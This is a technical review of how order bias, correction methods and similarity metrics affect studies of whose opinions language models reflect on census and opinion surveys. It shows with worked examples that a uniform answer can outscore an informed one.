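| 80:20 | 0.903 | 0.368 | 0.636 | 0.95 |
| 95:5 | 0.978 | 0.109 | 0.544 | 0.99 |
| 99:1 | 0.996 | 0.023 | 0.509 | 1.00 |

With a 99:1 pull, the adjusted response is almost uniform although the model still has a 70:30 preference underneath.

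In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the same additive model of log-odds for language models that judge which of two responses is better. They collected more than 410,000 judgements from 21 models, with each pair shown in both orders. They estimate the preference and the order effect separately, because averaging the probabilities doesn't recover the underlying preference when there is an order effect. Having both orders also helps separate the two, because a single answer of 0.903 could come from a 70:30 preference with an 80:20 pull from the order, or from a 90:10 preference with hardly any pull.

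Averaging log-odds gives the right answer only if preference and pull combine in this way. Suppose instead that a model answers from content 40 per cent of the time, again with a 70:30 preference, and picks the first slot the rest of the time. "Yes" then gets 0.88 when it comes first and 0.28 when it comes second. The plain average is 0.58 and the log-odds average gives 0.63, both below 0.70. Log-odds also become infinite when an estimated probability is 0 or 1, which can easily happen when a researcher estimates it from a few dozen written answers.

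Zheng and colleagues found that cyclic averaging made the models' answer distributions much smoother. They suggest that each order acts like a separate expert and that the combined judgement is more moderate. But averaging would flatten the distribution even if the model's preference never changed, as the arithmetic above shows. This does little harm on an exam, because the model selects the same answer whether its probability is 0.636 or 0.70. The difference does affect a similarity score, which uses the whole distribution.

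### Estimating the pull and dividing it out

If a model's pull is much the same from question to question, a researcher can measure it on a few questions and correct the rest without reordering them. PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, does this by treating the probability of each letter as a product:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × P(content)

The *prior* is the share that the letter would get whatever option it stood for. PriDe then works in three steps:

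1. Ask a small sample of the questions, such as 5 per cent, in every cyclic order.
2. Average the log-probabilities of each letter over the orders. Every option has appeared once under every letter, so the contents contribute equally to each and only the prior is left. Average the priors over the sampled questions.
3. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale.

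In the 70:30 example, A gets a probability of 0.903 when it stands for "yes" and 0.632 when it stands for "no". Averaging the log-odds of these two probabilities gives A a prior of 0.80. Dividing 0.903 by 0.80 and 0.097 by 0.20 gives 1.129 and 0.484, which rescale to 0.70 for "yes" and 0.30 for "no".

Zheng and colleagues compared PriDe with cyclic averaging on their 20 models. The table gives the average changes in points when the prompts contained no worked examples. A "cost" of 4 means four times as many queries as asking each question once.

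| Benchmark and method | Cost | Imbalance between letters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, cyclic averaging | 4 | −8.6 | +5.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, PriDe with 5% sample | 1.15 | −5.6 | +1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA, cyclic averaging | 5 | −11.2 | +7.9 |
| CommonsenseQA, PriDe with 5% sample | 1.2 | −6.9 | +1.7 |

PriDe removed about two thirds as much imbalance for roughly a quarter of the cost, but brought a much smaller gain in accuracy.

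The method assumes that order does not affect the model's view of the content, and that the prior carries over from the sampled questions to the others. Priors from one exam subject worked reasonably well on another, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. The second assumption is harder to meet in surveys because, unlike in these exams, the number of options varies between questions. A prior from two-option questions is of little use for estimating the prior on six-option questions, so a researcher would need a separate estimate for each number of options.

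An older method, *contextual calibration*, corrects for bias without reordering the answers. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 two labelled film reviews, followed by "N/A" in place of a third. An unbiased model should rate this empty input as 50 per cent positive, but GPT-3 gave 61.8 per cent. The researchers divided each answer's probability by the probability it received for the empty input, then rescaled the results to sum to 100 per cent. A real review rated 70 per cent positive would fall to 59 per cent. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 points with almost no extra computation.

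A truly empty input is hard to find. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) describe a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the model leaned towards "yes", probably because the two texts were identical. They instead estimate the bias from the model's average answer over a batch of real inputs, which requires no additional queries.

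On a survey with a fixed option order, this average would mix bias with opinion. If most questions list agreement first and the model tends to agree, A's average is high partly because of the model's opinion. Dividing by that average would remove some of the opinion the researcher wants to measure. PriDe avoids this problem because it rotates the options in its sample.

Dividing out a prior and averaging over orders also repair different things. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and split a common measure of bias, the unevenness with which a model picks the letters, into two factors:

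unevenness = flip rate × positional skew

The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes with the order of the options. The *positional skew* is how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the answer letters. The split into these two measures is exact when every option appears equally often in every position, because a question with a stable answer then adds the same number of picks to each letter.

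Dividing out the prior mainly lowered the skew and made almost none of the changing answers stable. Combining each order with its reverse made about a third of them stable, but some of those settled on a wrong option. Both methods roughly halved how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer, so they look equivalent on that measure alone. Survey questions have no answer key, so researchers can't use one to check whether a newly stable answer is better.

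Flips were most common where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities, so opinion questions without a clear favourite should be especially prone to order effects. Exam results may also make correction look unnecessary for strong models. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites Tamba, who tested four commercial models on all option orders and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between about 60 and 95 per cent. Above that range, the models got too many questions right for a bias to show, a limit that does not apply to survey questions.

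PriDe and both kinds of calibration need the model's token probabilities, so researchers can't apply them directly to most hosted commercial models. Zheng and colleagues approximated GPT-3.5 Turbo's probabilities by sampling 100 answers to each prompt. Didenko and colleagues conclude that reordering the options is the only workable remedy for models that return only text.

### The census answers after averaging

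After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the answer orders, the base models' answers had a normalised entropy of about 1 on every census question, including those that almost all people answer the same way. This was true of both the smallest and the largest models.

The 70:30 example shows why this result is limited evidence about the smallest models. They had the strongest A-bias, and the researchers averaged probabilities rather than log-odds, which could have hidden a moderate preference. The result is better evidence about larger base models with a weaker bias. With a 60:40 pull toward A, a 70:30 preference would have left an entropy of 0.89, clearly below 1. The larger models' entropy was also close to 1, so they probably had little preference.

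The entropy of instruction-tuned models' adjusted responses varied much more from question to question, so the content of the questions clearly affected their answers. These answers were still generally more even than those of the population.

More variation did not reliably bring these models' answers closer to people's. The researchers computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence from each model's adjusted response to the answers of the whole US population, to those of each of the 50 states, and to a uniform answer. Every model was closer on average to the uniform answer than to any of the human populations. Instruction tuning clearly reduced the distance to the census answers only in models with more than about 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest to the census answers, but it was closer to them than to a uniform answer on only 6 of the 25 questions.

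A model can fail this comparison even if it favours the more common answer. If 90 per cent of people say "No" and a model gives "No" 70 per cent of the time, the model's divergence is 0.22 bits from the people and 0.12 bits from a uniform answer. It would need to give "No" more than 73 per cent of the time to be closer to the people. Averaging over answer orders can bring a model below that threshold. A model with an 80:20 preference for "No" would pass, but if it also had an 80:20 bias toward the first slot, its plain average would be 72 per cent and it would fail. GPT-4's count of 6 may therefore be somewhat too low, though the error would have to affect many questions to change the overall picture.

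### Questions about facts that a model doesn't have

A language model has no sex, income or health insurance, so an even answer may be the only sensible one to some questions, such as the one about sex. This reasoning works less well for the question about giving birth in the past 12 months. The census form asks about "this person", and anyone guessing about an unknown person would say "No". A base model that had learned how common each answer is could do the same without having any personal facts.

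Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got almost the same results with prompts that address this objection. In one, they told the model that the question came from the American Community Survey, and in another, they asked it to answer as if it lived in a US household.

Their checks on opinion surveys are a stronger reply, because similarity scores are supposed to measure opinions. The adjusted responses of every model they tested were closer to uniform than to the responses of any of 60 demographic groups on the Pew questions behind OpinionQA, or any of 60 national populations on the questions behind GlobalOpinionQA. These comparisons used the two original studies' similarity measures instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the result doesn't depend on using that divergence. However, both checks left out OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, whose responses were the closest to people's on the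 census questions.

A model may have no opinions to report. If so, its near-uniform answers are not a flaw in the model, but a similarity score computed from them doesn't measure its opinions.

### Small models and lettered options

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that small models can't handle questions with lettered answers. If so, an even spread of answers from GPT-2 after adjustment for order may show only that the format was too hard for it.

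Zheng and colleagues' exam results help to show the limits of this excuse. The base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters got 36.0 per cent of the ARC-Challenge questions right in the original order, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Cyclic averaging raised its score to 55.8 per cent, and raised its MMLU score from 35.8 to 46.6 per cent. The model's preference for certain letters had masked its response to the content.

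If the same thing had happened on the census questions, averaging would have revealed a preference there too. Llama 2 was among the census study's base models, and its adjusted answers were nearly uniform, like the others'. The lettered format is therefore a poor explanation for near-uniform answers in base models of this size and above. It is still a plausible explanation for models with a few hundred million parameters, which Zheng and colleagues didn't test.

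### What a model would have written

An instruction-tuned model may start its reply with "Sure" or decline to answer instead of giving a letter. The letter probabilities then describe a reply that it would seldom give. For most census questions, none of the five tokens that OpenAI's interface returned was an option letter until the researchers told the models to respond with a single letter.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's most probable answer letter differs from the answer it writes. They put 414 OpinionQA questions on public issues to six instruction-tuned models, with each question's options in ten random orders. A classifier that was 99 per cent accurate in tests sorted the written answers into the options. The letter and the written answer differed in 66.2 per cent of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and in 13.3 per cent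 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

Refusals caused much of the mismatch. The smallest Llama 2 Chat model refused up to about half the questions, whereas the largest refused fewer than a tenth. Even without the refusals, a considerable mismatch remained.

Prompt wording also mattered. When the prompt contained a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", C was the most probable letter for the largest Llama 2 Chat about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when the prompt told the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly. One of the census study's alternative prompts contains the same dummy example. Averaging over orders would cancel a fixed pull towards C, but a pull this strong would also make any real preference look weaker. Near-uniform adjusted answers to that prompt are therefore weak support for the main result.

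Written answers were generally steadier than answers read from letter probabilities when the order changed. Wang and colleagues calculated the entropy of each model's choices over the ten orders, where 0 means the same choice every time. When they told the models to give only a single letter, the smallest Llama 2 Chat had an entropy of 0.94 by letter probabilities and 0.38 in its written answers. Some of this steadiness may come from refusals, since a model that refuses in every order is perfectly consistent. The largest version had similar entropy by both methods, 0.54 by letter probabilities and 0.51 in written answers, and Mixtral's written answers were less steady than its letter probabilities.

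Exam questions provide a check with fewer refusals. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on MMLU, also applied PriDe to the letter probabilities. In the two models whose written and first-token answers differed more than half the time, the written answers had less letter bias than the corrected probabilities. Order still affected the written answers, though. When the options were shuffled, the entropy of the choices made by Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model was 0.87 by letter probabilities and 0.56 in writing. For a Mistral model whose written and first-token answers usually agreed, it was 0.52 by either measure.

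The census study does not directly address this objection, because all its prompt versions rely on token probabilities. The objection matters little for the base models, which don't follow instructions and for which the next token is the natural thing to measure, so the finding that their answers are near-uniform still holds. For instruction-tuned models, especially small ones that often refuse, the adjusted response describes the letter probabilities and may differ from what a user would read. A researcher who wants to know what these models answer has to collect written replies with the answer options in several orders and report refusals separately.

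## Why does an even spread of answers score well?

A uniform answer contains no information about a question, but it often gets a higher similarity score than an answer that correctly names the most popular option. In the example question, 15, 45, 30 and 10 per cent of people choose the four options, while a uniform answer gives each 25 per cent.

### Two uninformed answers with good scores

The uniform answer, U, differs from the people's shares by 0.10, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15, so its total variation distance is

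TV = ½ (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.25

For the Wasserstein distance, the people's cumulative shares are 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90, and those of the uniform answer are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75:

W = 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.35

similarity = 1 − 0.35/3 = 0.883

For the Jensen–Shannon distance, the midpoint M is 0.20, 0.35, 0.275 and 0.175:

KL(P‖M) = 0.15 log₂(0.15/0.20) + 0.45 log₂(0.45/0.35) + 0.30 log₂(0.30/0.275) + 0.10 log₂(0.10/0.175) = 0.058

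KL(U‖M) = 0.25 [log₂(0.25/0.20) + log₂(0.25/0.35) + log₂(0.25/0.275) + log₂(0.25/0.175)] = 0.053

JSD = ½ (0.058 + 0.053) = 0.056

The distance is the square root, 0.236, and the similarity is 0.764.

Now suppose that a model gives the people's shares in reverse: 10, 30, 45 and 15 per cent. If the options run from strong agreement to strong disagreement, 60 per cent of people agree and the model has 60 per cent disagreeing. This mirror-image answer gets

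TV = ½ (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.20

W = 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.30, a similarity of 0.900

The midpoint is 0.125, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125. Each of the people's shares is either 1.2 or 0.8 times the midpoint, and so is each of the model's, which makes the two halves of the Jensen–Shannon divergence equal:

JSD = 0.60 log₂ 1.2 + 0.40 log₂ 0.8 = 0.029

The distance is 0.170 and the similarity is 0.830.

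| Answer | Shares (%) | Total variation distance | Wasserstein similarity | Jensen–Shannon similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, names the favourite | 0, 100, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 0.783 | 0.407 |
| Uniform | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.25 | 0.883 | 0.764 |
| Mirror image | 10, 30, 45, 15 | 0.20 | 0.900 | 0.830 |

On all three measures, the only answer with the right favourite ranks last, and the one with the opposite opinion ranks first. The measures depend on the size of the gaps between the two sets of shares, not on which option is most popular or which side has the majority.

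The mirror-image answer is partly right, because three quarters of people chose one of the two middle options. Reversing the direction lowers the score only slightly when the majority is as small as 60:40. But if 70, 20, 8 and 2 per cent of people chose the four options, the mirror image would have a total variation distance of 0.80, compared with 0.45 for the uniform answer. A reversed opinion can therefore score well mainly on questions where people are divided.

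This also happens with real survey questions. Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *RADIUS*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 1,000 people whose profiles came from shopping histories. On an OpinionQA question about regularly limiting sugar, about 57 per cent of the human respondents chose the first answer, compared with 34 per cent of the simulated ones. Although the majority was reversed, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was only 0.03, and the simulated answers would score about 0.80 on GlobalOpinionQA's measure.

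Łajewska and colleagues also reproduced a model that another team had trained to match answers to the World Values Survey. The training reduced the total variation distance on 82.5 per cent of the test questions. On 45.9 per cent of those improved questions, the model's top option still differed from people's.

### The lowest score a uniform answer can get

A uniform answer is furthest from the population when everyone chooses the same option. For the Wasserstein distance, the worst case is that everyone chooses one end of the scale. On a four-point scale, the uniform answer's four quarters then have to move 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps:

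W = (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5

similarity = 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5

A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options on every question can't score below 0.5 on OpinionQA's metric, whatever the population thinks. Its score is lowest when everyone in the population picks the option at one end of the scale. Even then it scores 0.5 for any number of options, because the average distance from one end is always half the length of the scale.

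For the Jensen–Shannon distance with four options, the midpoint is 0.625 on the option that everyone chose and 0.125 on each of the others:

KL(P‖M) = log₂(1/0.625) = 0.678

KL(U‖M) = 0.25 log₂(0.25/0.625) + 0.75 log₂ 2 = 0.420

JSD = ½ (0.678 + 0.420) = 0.549

With four options, a uniform answer scores lowest when everyone surveyed picks the same option. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions is then 0.741 (using base-2 logarithms), so the similarity, which is one minus the distance, can't fall below 0.26. This minimum is 0.44 with two options and 0.13 with ten, because a uniform answer puts less probability on the option everyone picked when there are more options.

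A confident answer, unlike an even spread, can score 0. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves that the Jensen–Shannon divergence reaches its maximum if and only if the two distributions have no option in common. A model that puts all its probability on an option nobody chose therefore scores 0 on GlobalOpinionQA's measure. To score 0 on OpinionQA's, it must put all its probability at one end of the scale when everyone chose the other end.

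### The best guess when the options are unknown

The uniform answer also does well on average. Someone might know that the four shares are 45, 30, 15 and 10 per cent but have no idea which option got which. For several of the measures, this person can do no better than answer uniformly.

The proof needs two properties of the distance D. First, relabelling the options in the same way for both distributions must not change D. Second, D must be *convex*, which means that the distance to a blend of several distributions is never greater than the average of the distances to each of them. Total variation distance, Kullback–Leibler divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence have both properties. All three are *f-divergences*, and *Transport f-divergences* (Li, 2025) lists the properties of this family.

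With k options, there are k! ways to assign the shares to the options, and to the guesser they are all equally likely. Write πP for the population's shares in the order π. The average distance of a guess Q is

average(Q) = (1/k!) Σ D(πP, Q)

1. Rearranging the population while the guess stays fixed has the same effect as rearranging the guess in the opposite way while the population stays fixed. The average is therefore also (1/k!) Σ D(P, πQ).
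2. Because D is convex, this average is at least as large as the distance from P to the blend of all the rearranged guesses.
3. In that blend, every share of Q falls on every option equally often, so each option gets 1/k. The blend is the uniform answer.
4. Rearranging the uniform answer changes nothing, so its distance is D(P, U) in every case, and so is its average.

Together these steps give

average(Q) ≥ D(P, U) = average(U)

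The argument works for any set of shares, so the guesser doesn't need to know those either. In the example, a person who knew the four correct shares but assigned them to the answers at random would score worse on average than someone who gave the uniform answer. Their average total variation distance would be 0.30, against 0.25 for the uniform answer, and their average Jensen–Shannon divergence would be 0.107, against 0.056.

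Other guesses can sometimes score as well as the uniform answer. If everyone chose the same unknown option, the total variation distance would be one minus the share that the guess gave to that option. Averaged over the k options, this distance is 1 − 1/k for every guess, so a confident guess would do as well on average as a uniform one.

The proof doesn't cover the Jensen–Shannon *distance*, which Durmus and colleagues use, because taking the square root destroys convexity. Suppose people split 70:30 on a two-option question and the guesser doesn't know which option is more popular. A uniform answer has a distance of 0.174. Guessing a 70:30 split in one direction gives a distance of 0 half the time and 0.345 otherwise, so it averages 0.172, slightly better than the uniform answer. If people are unanimous, a uniform answer has a distance of 0.558, while a confident guess averages 0.5.

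With two options, a guess of this kind never does worse on average than the uniform answer. The Jensen–Shannon distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between the two possible populations is at most twice the distance from either one to the uniform answer. With more options, the uniform answer can score better. In the four-option example, its distance is 0.236, while the correct shares in a random order average 0.306.

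### Why Wasserstein distance favours the middle

The Wasserstein distance is also convex, but it depends on the order of the options. Moving an option to another place on the scale changes how many steps separate it from the others, so the first step of the proof fails.

A middle option is never as far from the right answer as an end option can be. Suppose everyone chose the same option on a four-point scale, and each of the four is equally likely to be the one. The guesses then compare as follows:

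| Guess | Average distance in steps | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| All on the first option | 1.50 | 0.500 |
| Uniform | 1.25 | 0.583 |
| All on the second option | 1.00 | 0.667 |
| Half on the second, half on the third | 1.00 | 0.667 |

*Wasserstein medians* (Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger, 2023) gives the general rule for this case. The best guesses put all their weight on the medians of the possible positions, which here are the second and third options, and any split between those two is equally good.

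When people's answers are spread out, the best guess is less extreme. The Wasserstein distance adds up the gaps between cumulative shares, and the guess that minimises an average gap is the median of the possible values. An end option could have any of the population's shares, so the best guess for it is their median. For shares of 45, 30, 15 and 10 per cent, any value from 15 to 30 is equally good, so the uniform answer, which gives each option 25 per cent, is as good as any other. For shares of 70, 20, 8 and 2 per cent, the median lies between 8 and 20, so the uniform answer puts too much on the ends. Its average similarity is 0.750, compared with 0.767 for a guess of 14, 36, 36 and 14 per cent.

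A guesser therefore gains more by choosing the middle when people are more united. Łajewska and colleagues report that, in tests on four surveys, a bell-shaped guess that ignored the questions always had a smaller Wasserstein distance from people's answers than a uniform answer did. The bell-shaped guess was also slightly better by total variation distance, which doesn't account for how far apart answers are on the scale, so part of its advantage must come from where people's answers fall.

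*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes a model that, on a ten-point question, put 90 per cent of its probability on 5. The paper calls this "fence-sitting". The most common answer among the middle-aged American men the model was meant to represent was 10, chosen by 37 per cent. A model that put everything on 5 would get a Wasserstein similarity of at least 0.44 with any population, even one in which everybody chose 10. The Jensen–Shannon similarity with that population would be 0.

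### Averaging over orders can raise the score

Averaging a model's answers over several orders of the options removes a fixed order bias. Convexity means that it can also raise the similarity score. If Q₁ to Qₘ are the model's answers in m different orders, matched back to the original options, then

D(P, (Q₁ + … + Qₘ)/m) ≤ (1/m) [D(P, Q₁) + … + D(P, Qₘ)]

The averaged answer is never farther from the human answers than the separate answers are on average. This holds for total variation distance, Wasserstein distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence.

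Take a model that always picks the first option in the list. Over four cyclic shifts, it puts all its weight on each of the four answers once, and the average is uniform. On the example question, the similarities change like this:

| Similarity based on | Mean over the four separate orders | After averaging the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.625 | 0.883 |
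| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.252 | 0.764 |

The model never read the options, yet its Jensen–Shannon similarity is three times as high after the correction.

Forecasters see the same effect when they combine predictions. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) shows that, for a large class of scoring rules, an average of several forecasts scores better than the individual forecasts do on average, by exactly the amount that they disagree with one another. The class includes the Brier score, which uses squared differences between shares. It doesn't include the measures in the table, but squared differences show where the gain comes from. In the example, the mean squared distance falls from 0.825 for the separate orders to 0.075 for the averaged answer. The difference of 0.75 depends only on how far the model's four answers lie from their average,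 so it would be the same for any population and smaller for a model with less order bias.

The inequality compares the averaged answer's score with the mean score over orders, not with the score in the survey's own order, which may happen to suit the model. Suppose 70, 20, 8 and 2 per cent of people choose the four options. A model that always picks the first option listed has a Wasserstein similarity of 0.86 in the original order and 0.14 in reverse, a mean of 0.50. Averaging its two answers gives 0.64, above the mean but well below the original score. Averaging over orders therefore lowers the published score of a model whose bias happened to match the population and raises the score of a model whose bias didn't.

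The square root in the Jensen–Shannon distance again removes the guarantee, so an answer averaged over option orders can score below the mean of the separate scores. If everyone chooses A over B and the model always picks whichever is listed first, the two orders score 1 and 0, for a mean of 0.5, but the averaged answer scores 0.44. Averaging still produced a large gain in the four-option example.

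### Which group does a uniform answer resemble?

Researchers often compare one model with several groups to find the one it matches best. For a model that answers uniformly, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a group's answers to the model's depends on nothing but the group's entropy:

KL(P‖U) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / (1/k))

= Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ + log₂ k Σ pᵢ

= log₂ k − H(P)

In the example, this is 2 − 1.78 = 0.22 bits. For a second group that splits 5, 70, 20 and 5 per cent, it is 2 − 1.26 = 0.74 bits. The model would give the same answer to any question with four options, but it seems much closer to the first group because that group is more divided. Across a whole survey, a uniform model will seem most aligned with the group whose answers are most even.

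If h is the normalised entropy, the identity becomes (log₂ k) × (1 − h). Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues print it as k(1 − h), which would give 0.44 instead of 0.22 for the example.

Their census comparison uses the divergence in the other direction, from the model to the group. For a uniform answer, this is

KL(U‖P) = −log₂ k − (1/k) Σ log₂ pᵢ

Here every option counts equally, however few people chose it, so rare answers have a large effect. Compare two groups:

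| Group's shares (%) | Entropy in bits | KL(P‖U) | KL(U‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33, 33, 33, 1 | 1.65 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| 60, 20, 10, 10 | 1.57 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The first group's answers have the higher entropy, so they are closer to the uniform answer in one direction, but they are twice as far away in the other because only 1 per cent of the group chose the last option. Higher entropy therefore does not guarantee higher apparent alignment, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between the two in the census study.

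The Wasserstein distance doesn't follow entropy exactly either. A group split evenly between the two ends of a four-point scale has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does a group split evenly between the first two options. A uniform answer has a similarity of 0.833 with the first group and 0.667 with the second. Under this metric, a uniform model appears closer to a polarised group than to one that leans to one side.

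### The case for these metrics

A forecaster who knows nothing about the outcome should spread the probability evenly, and a good measure of forecasts should allow for that. Jon Williamson (2018) argues in *Justifying the principle of indifference* that equal degrees of belief minimise the worst expected loss when there is no evidence, or when the evidence bears equally on all the possibilities. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) give the mathematics behind this kind of argument in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*. Among the distributions that the evidence allows, the one with the highest entropy also minimises the worst expected *log loss*. If the evidence allows every distribution, the uniform distribution has the highest entropy.

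Log loss is −log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. With four options, a uniform forecast always has a loss of 2 bits. Any other forecast gives at least one option less than 25 per cent, and has a loss of more than 2 bits if that option occurs. A forecast of 97 per cent on one option and 1 per cent on each of the others has a loss of 0.04 bits if the first option occurs and 6.6 bits otherwise.

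Similarly, no answer has a higher guaranteed minimum similarity score than the uniform one, whether the score is based on total variation, Wasserstein or Jensen–Shannon distance. A metric that gave the uniform answer a very low score would reward unjustified confidence. On this view, the confident answer to the example question deserves its low score because it gives zero probability to the options that 55 per cent of people chose.

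Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticise choosing by the worst case, but they warn that it has problems. The approach also applies only to someone without relevant evidence. A language model's training text contains a lot of evidence about people, so a uniform answer to, for example, the census question about giving birth is safe but isn't the best forecast available.

The metrics are defensible as measures of forecast error. A Wasserstein similarity of 0.883 means that the model's answers would have to move by an average of 0.35 of a step to match the people's. It isn't evidence that the model shares the people's opinions, because a uniform spread of answers gets the same score without expressing any opinion.

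One remedy is to keep the distance and move the zero point. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, a benchmark of how well models predict human answers, rescale the total variation distance so that a uniform answer gets 0 and a perfect match gets 100:

score = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q)/TV(P, U))

On the example question alone, the confident answer would get 100 × (1 − 0.55/0.25) = −120. The mirror-image answer would get 100 × (1 − 0.20/0.25) = 20, so a model can earn a positive score even when it puts the majority on the wrong side.

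## Which findings about whose opinions models reflect are affected?

A similarity score can depend on how evenly a group's answers are spread, so the group with the highest score isn't always the one whose opinions the model best reflects. The 2023 papers that introduced OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA both ranked groups or countries by similarity and drew conclusions from those rankings. This problem affects some of their conclusions much more than others.

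### What the 2023 papers concluded

Santurkar and colleagues scored nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on OpinionQA. The four base models' answers were closest to those of lower-income people, moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics. The researchers suggest this may be because all four were trained on snapshots of the internet and so imitate similar pools of writers.

OpenAI's instruction-tuned models matched liberal, wealthy, well-educated and non-religious people better. These groups resemble the crowdworkers who rated answers for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. Many of those crowdworkers were young and had a college degree. The researchers warn against reading too much into the resemblance, because OpenAI hasn't published who rated answers for its commercial models. They also name groups that every model represented poorly, including people aged 65 or over, widowed people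 and those who often attend religious services. InstructGPT had almost no crowdworkers aged 65 or over.

Durmus and colleagues tested one instruction-tuned model from Anthropic on GlobalOpinionQA. When they asked the questions without naming a country, its answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. They attribute this to mostly English training text and to human feedback mainly from North Americans. The amount of human-feedback training had no strong effect on which populations the model matched.

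### The smallest model scored highest

OpenAI's ada, a base model with 350 million parameters, was the smallest of the nine models that Santurkar and colleagues tested. It had the highest score for nearly every group, although j1-jumbo from AI21 Labs scored slightly higher for Muslims and Hindus. The table compares ada with two OpenAI models with 175 billion parameters each, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-003.

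| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 0.828 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.698 |

Across all the groups, ada's alignment scores ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84 and text-davinci-003's from about 0.66 to 0.72, so ada's lowest score was higher than text-davinci-003's highest.

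The model ada probably scored higher than text-davinci-003, which is 500 times its size, because ada spread its answers more evenly, not because it matched Americans' opinions better. On the example question, a uniform answer has a Wasserstein similarity of 0.883, while a confident answer that picks the most popular option has 0.783. That difference of 0.10 is close to the 0.117 gap between ada and text-davinci-003 for moderates.

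This weakens the claim that human-feedback training made models less representative. The tuned models scored lower because their answer distributions were further from people's, but much of that distance could come from greater confidence rather than different opinions. Santurkar and colleagues also report that most models match the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. A model could get such a score without holding different positions from the public, by spreading its answers too widely or too narrowly.

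### Groups with more even answers get higher scores

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who ran the census study, tested whether the evenness of groups' answers could explain how the groups rank in similarity to a model. They compared the entropy of each group's answers, which measures evenness, with the group's similarity to a model. They used about 1,500 Pew questions with 60 US groups and about 2,300 global questions with 60 countries.

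Similarity rose roughly in a straight line with entropy on both sets of questions, most clearly after the researchers averaged the models' answers over different option orders. The groups that Santurkar and colleagues had singled out also fit the pattern:

| Category | Groups singled out in 2023 | How even their answers are |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Low income, matched well by base models | Most even in the category |
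| Ideology | Moderates, matched well by base models | Most even in the category |
| Religion | Protestants and Catholics, matched well by base models | Most even in the category |
| Age | 65 or over, matched poorly | Least even in the category |
| Marital status | Widowed, matched poorly | Least even in the category |

A correlation across 60 groups doesn't prove that the evenness of a group's answers causes its high score, because a model that really shared the views of moderates would also score highest with an evenly divided group. But the same pattern appeared in models with different training data, and a near-uniform model must produce a similar pattern because its divergence from a group depends on the group's entropy. In the census study, base models gave near-uniform answers after averaging, so for them evenness is a better explanation than a shared pool of internet writers.

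The finding about older and widowed people is also doubtful. The base model ada scored 0.028 lower for people aged 65 or over than for those under 30, and a lack of older crowdworkers can't explain that gap because base models are trained without crowdworkers. The gap was only 0.002 in text-davinci-003, which crowdworkers could have influenced.

In the conference version of the census paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that the pattern explains some of the earlier findings, while in another version they write that it "partially explains" them. The weaker wording suits the evidence better, because the Pew and global tests didn't include OpenAI's models. The researchers suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups could also be an artefact, but they didn't test this on the Pew answers of the models that had shown the shift.

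### Three models that didn't follow the pattern

On the Pew questions, three models were exceptions to the pattern when the options were in the survey's order. For Llama 2 70B Chat and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 Instruct, a group's similarity to the model was unrelated to the entropy of the group's answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that these models had the most pre-training compute of those they tested. However, the base versions had the same pre-training and weren't outliers, so instruction tuning must have contributed.

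After the researchers averaged over option orders, the three models' similarities to the groups followed almost the same trend as those of their base versions and all the other models. Order bias may have produced the unusual rankings, in which case averaging removed it, or the models may have had real preferences that averaging diluted. The re-analysis can't separate these explanations because it compares only the averaged answers with the groups.

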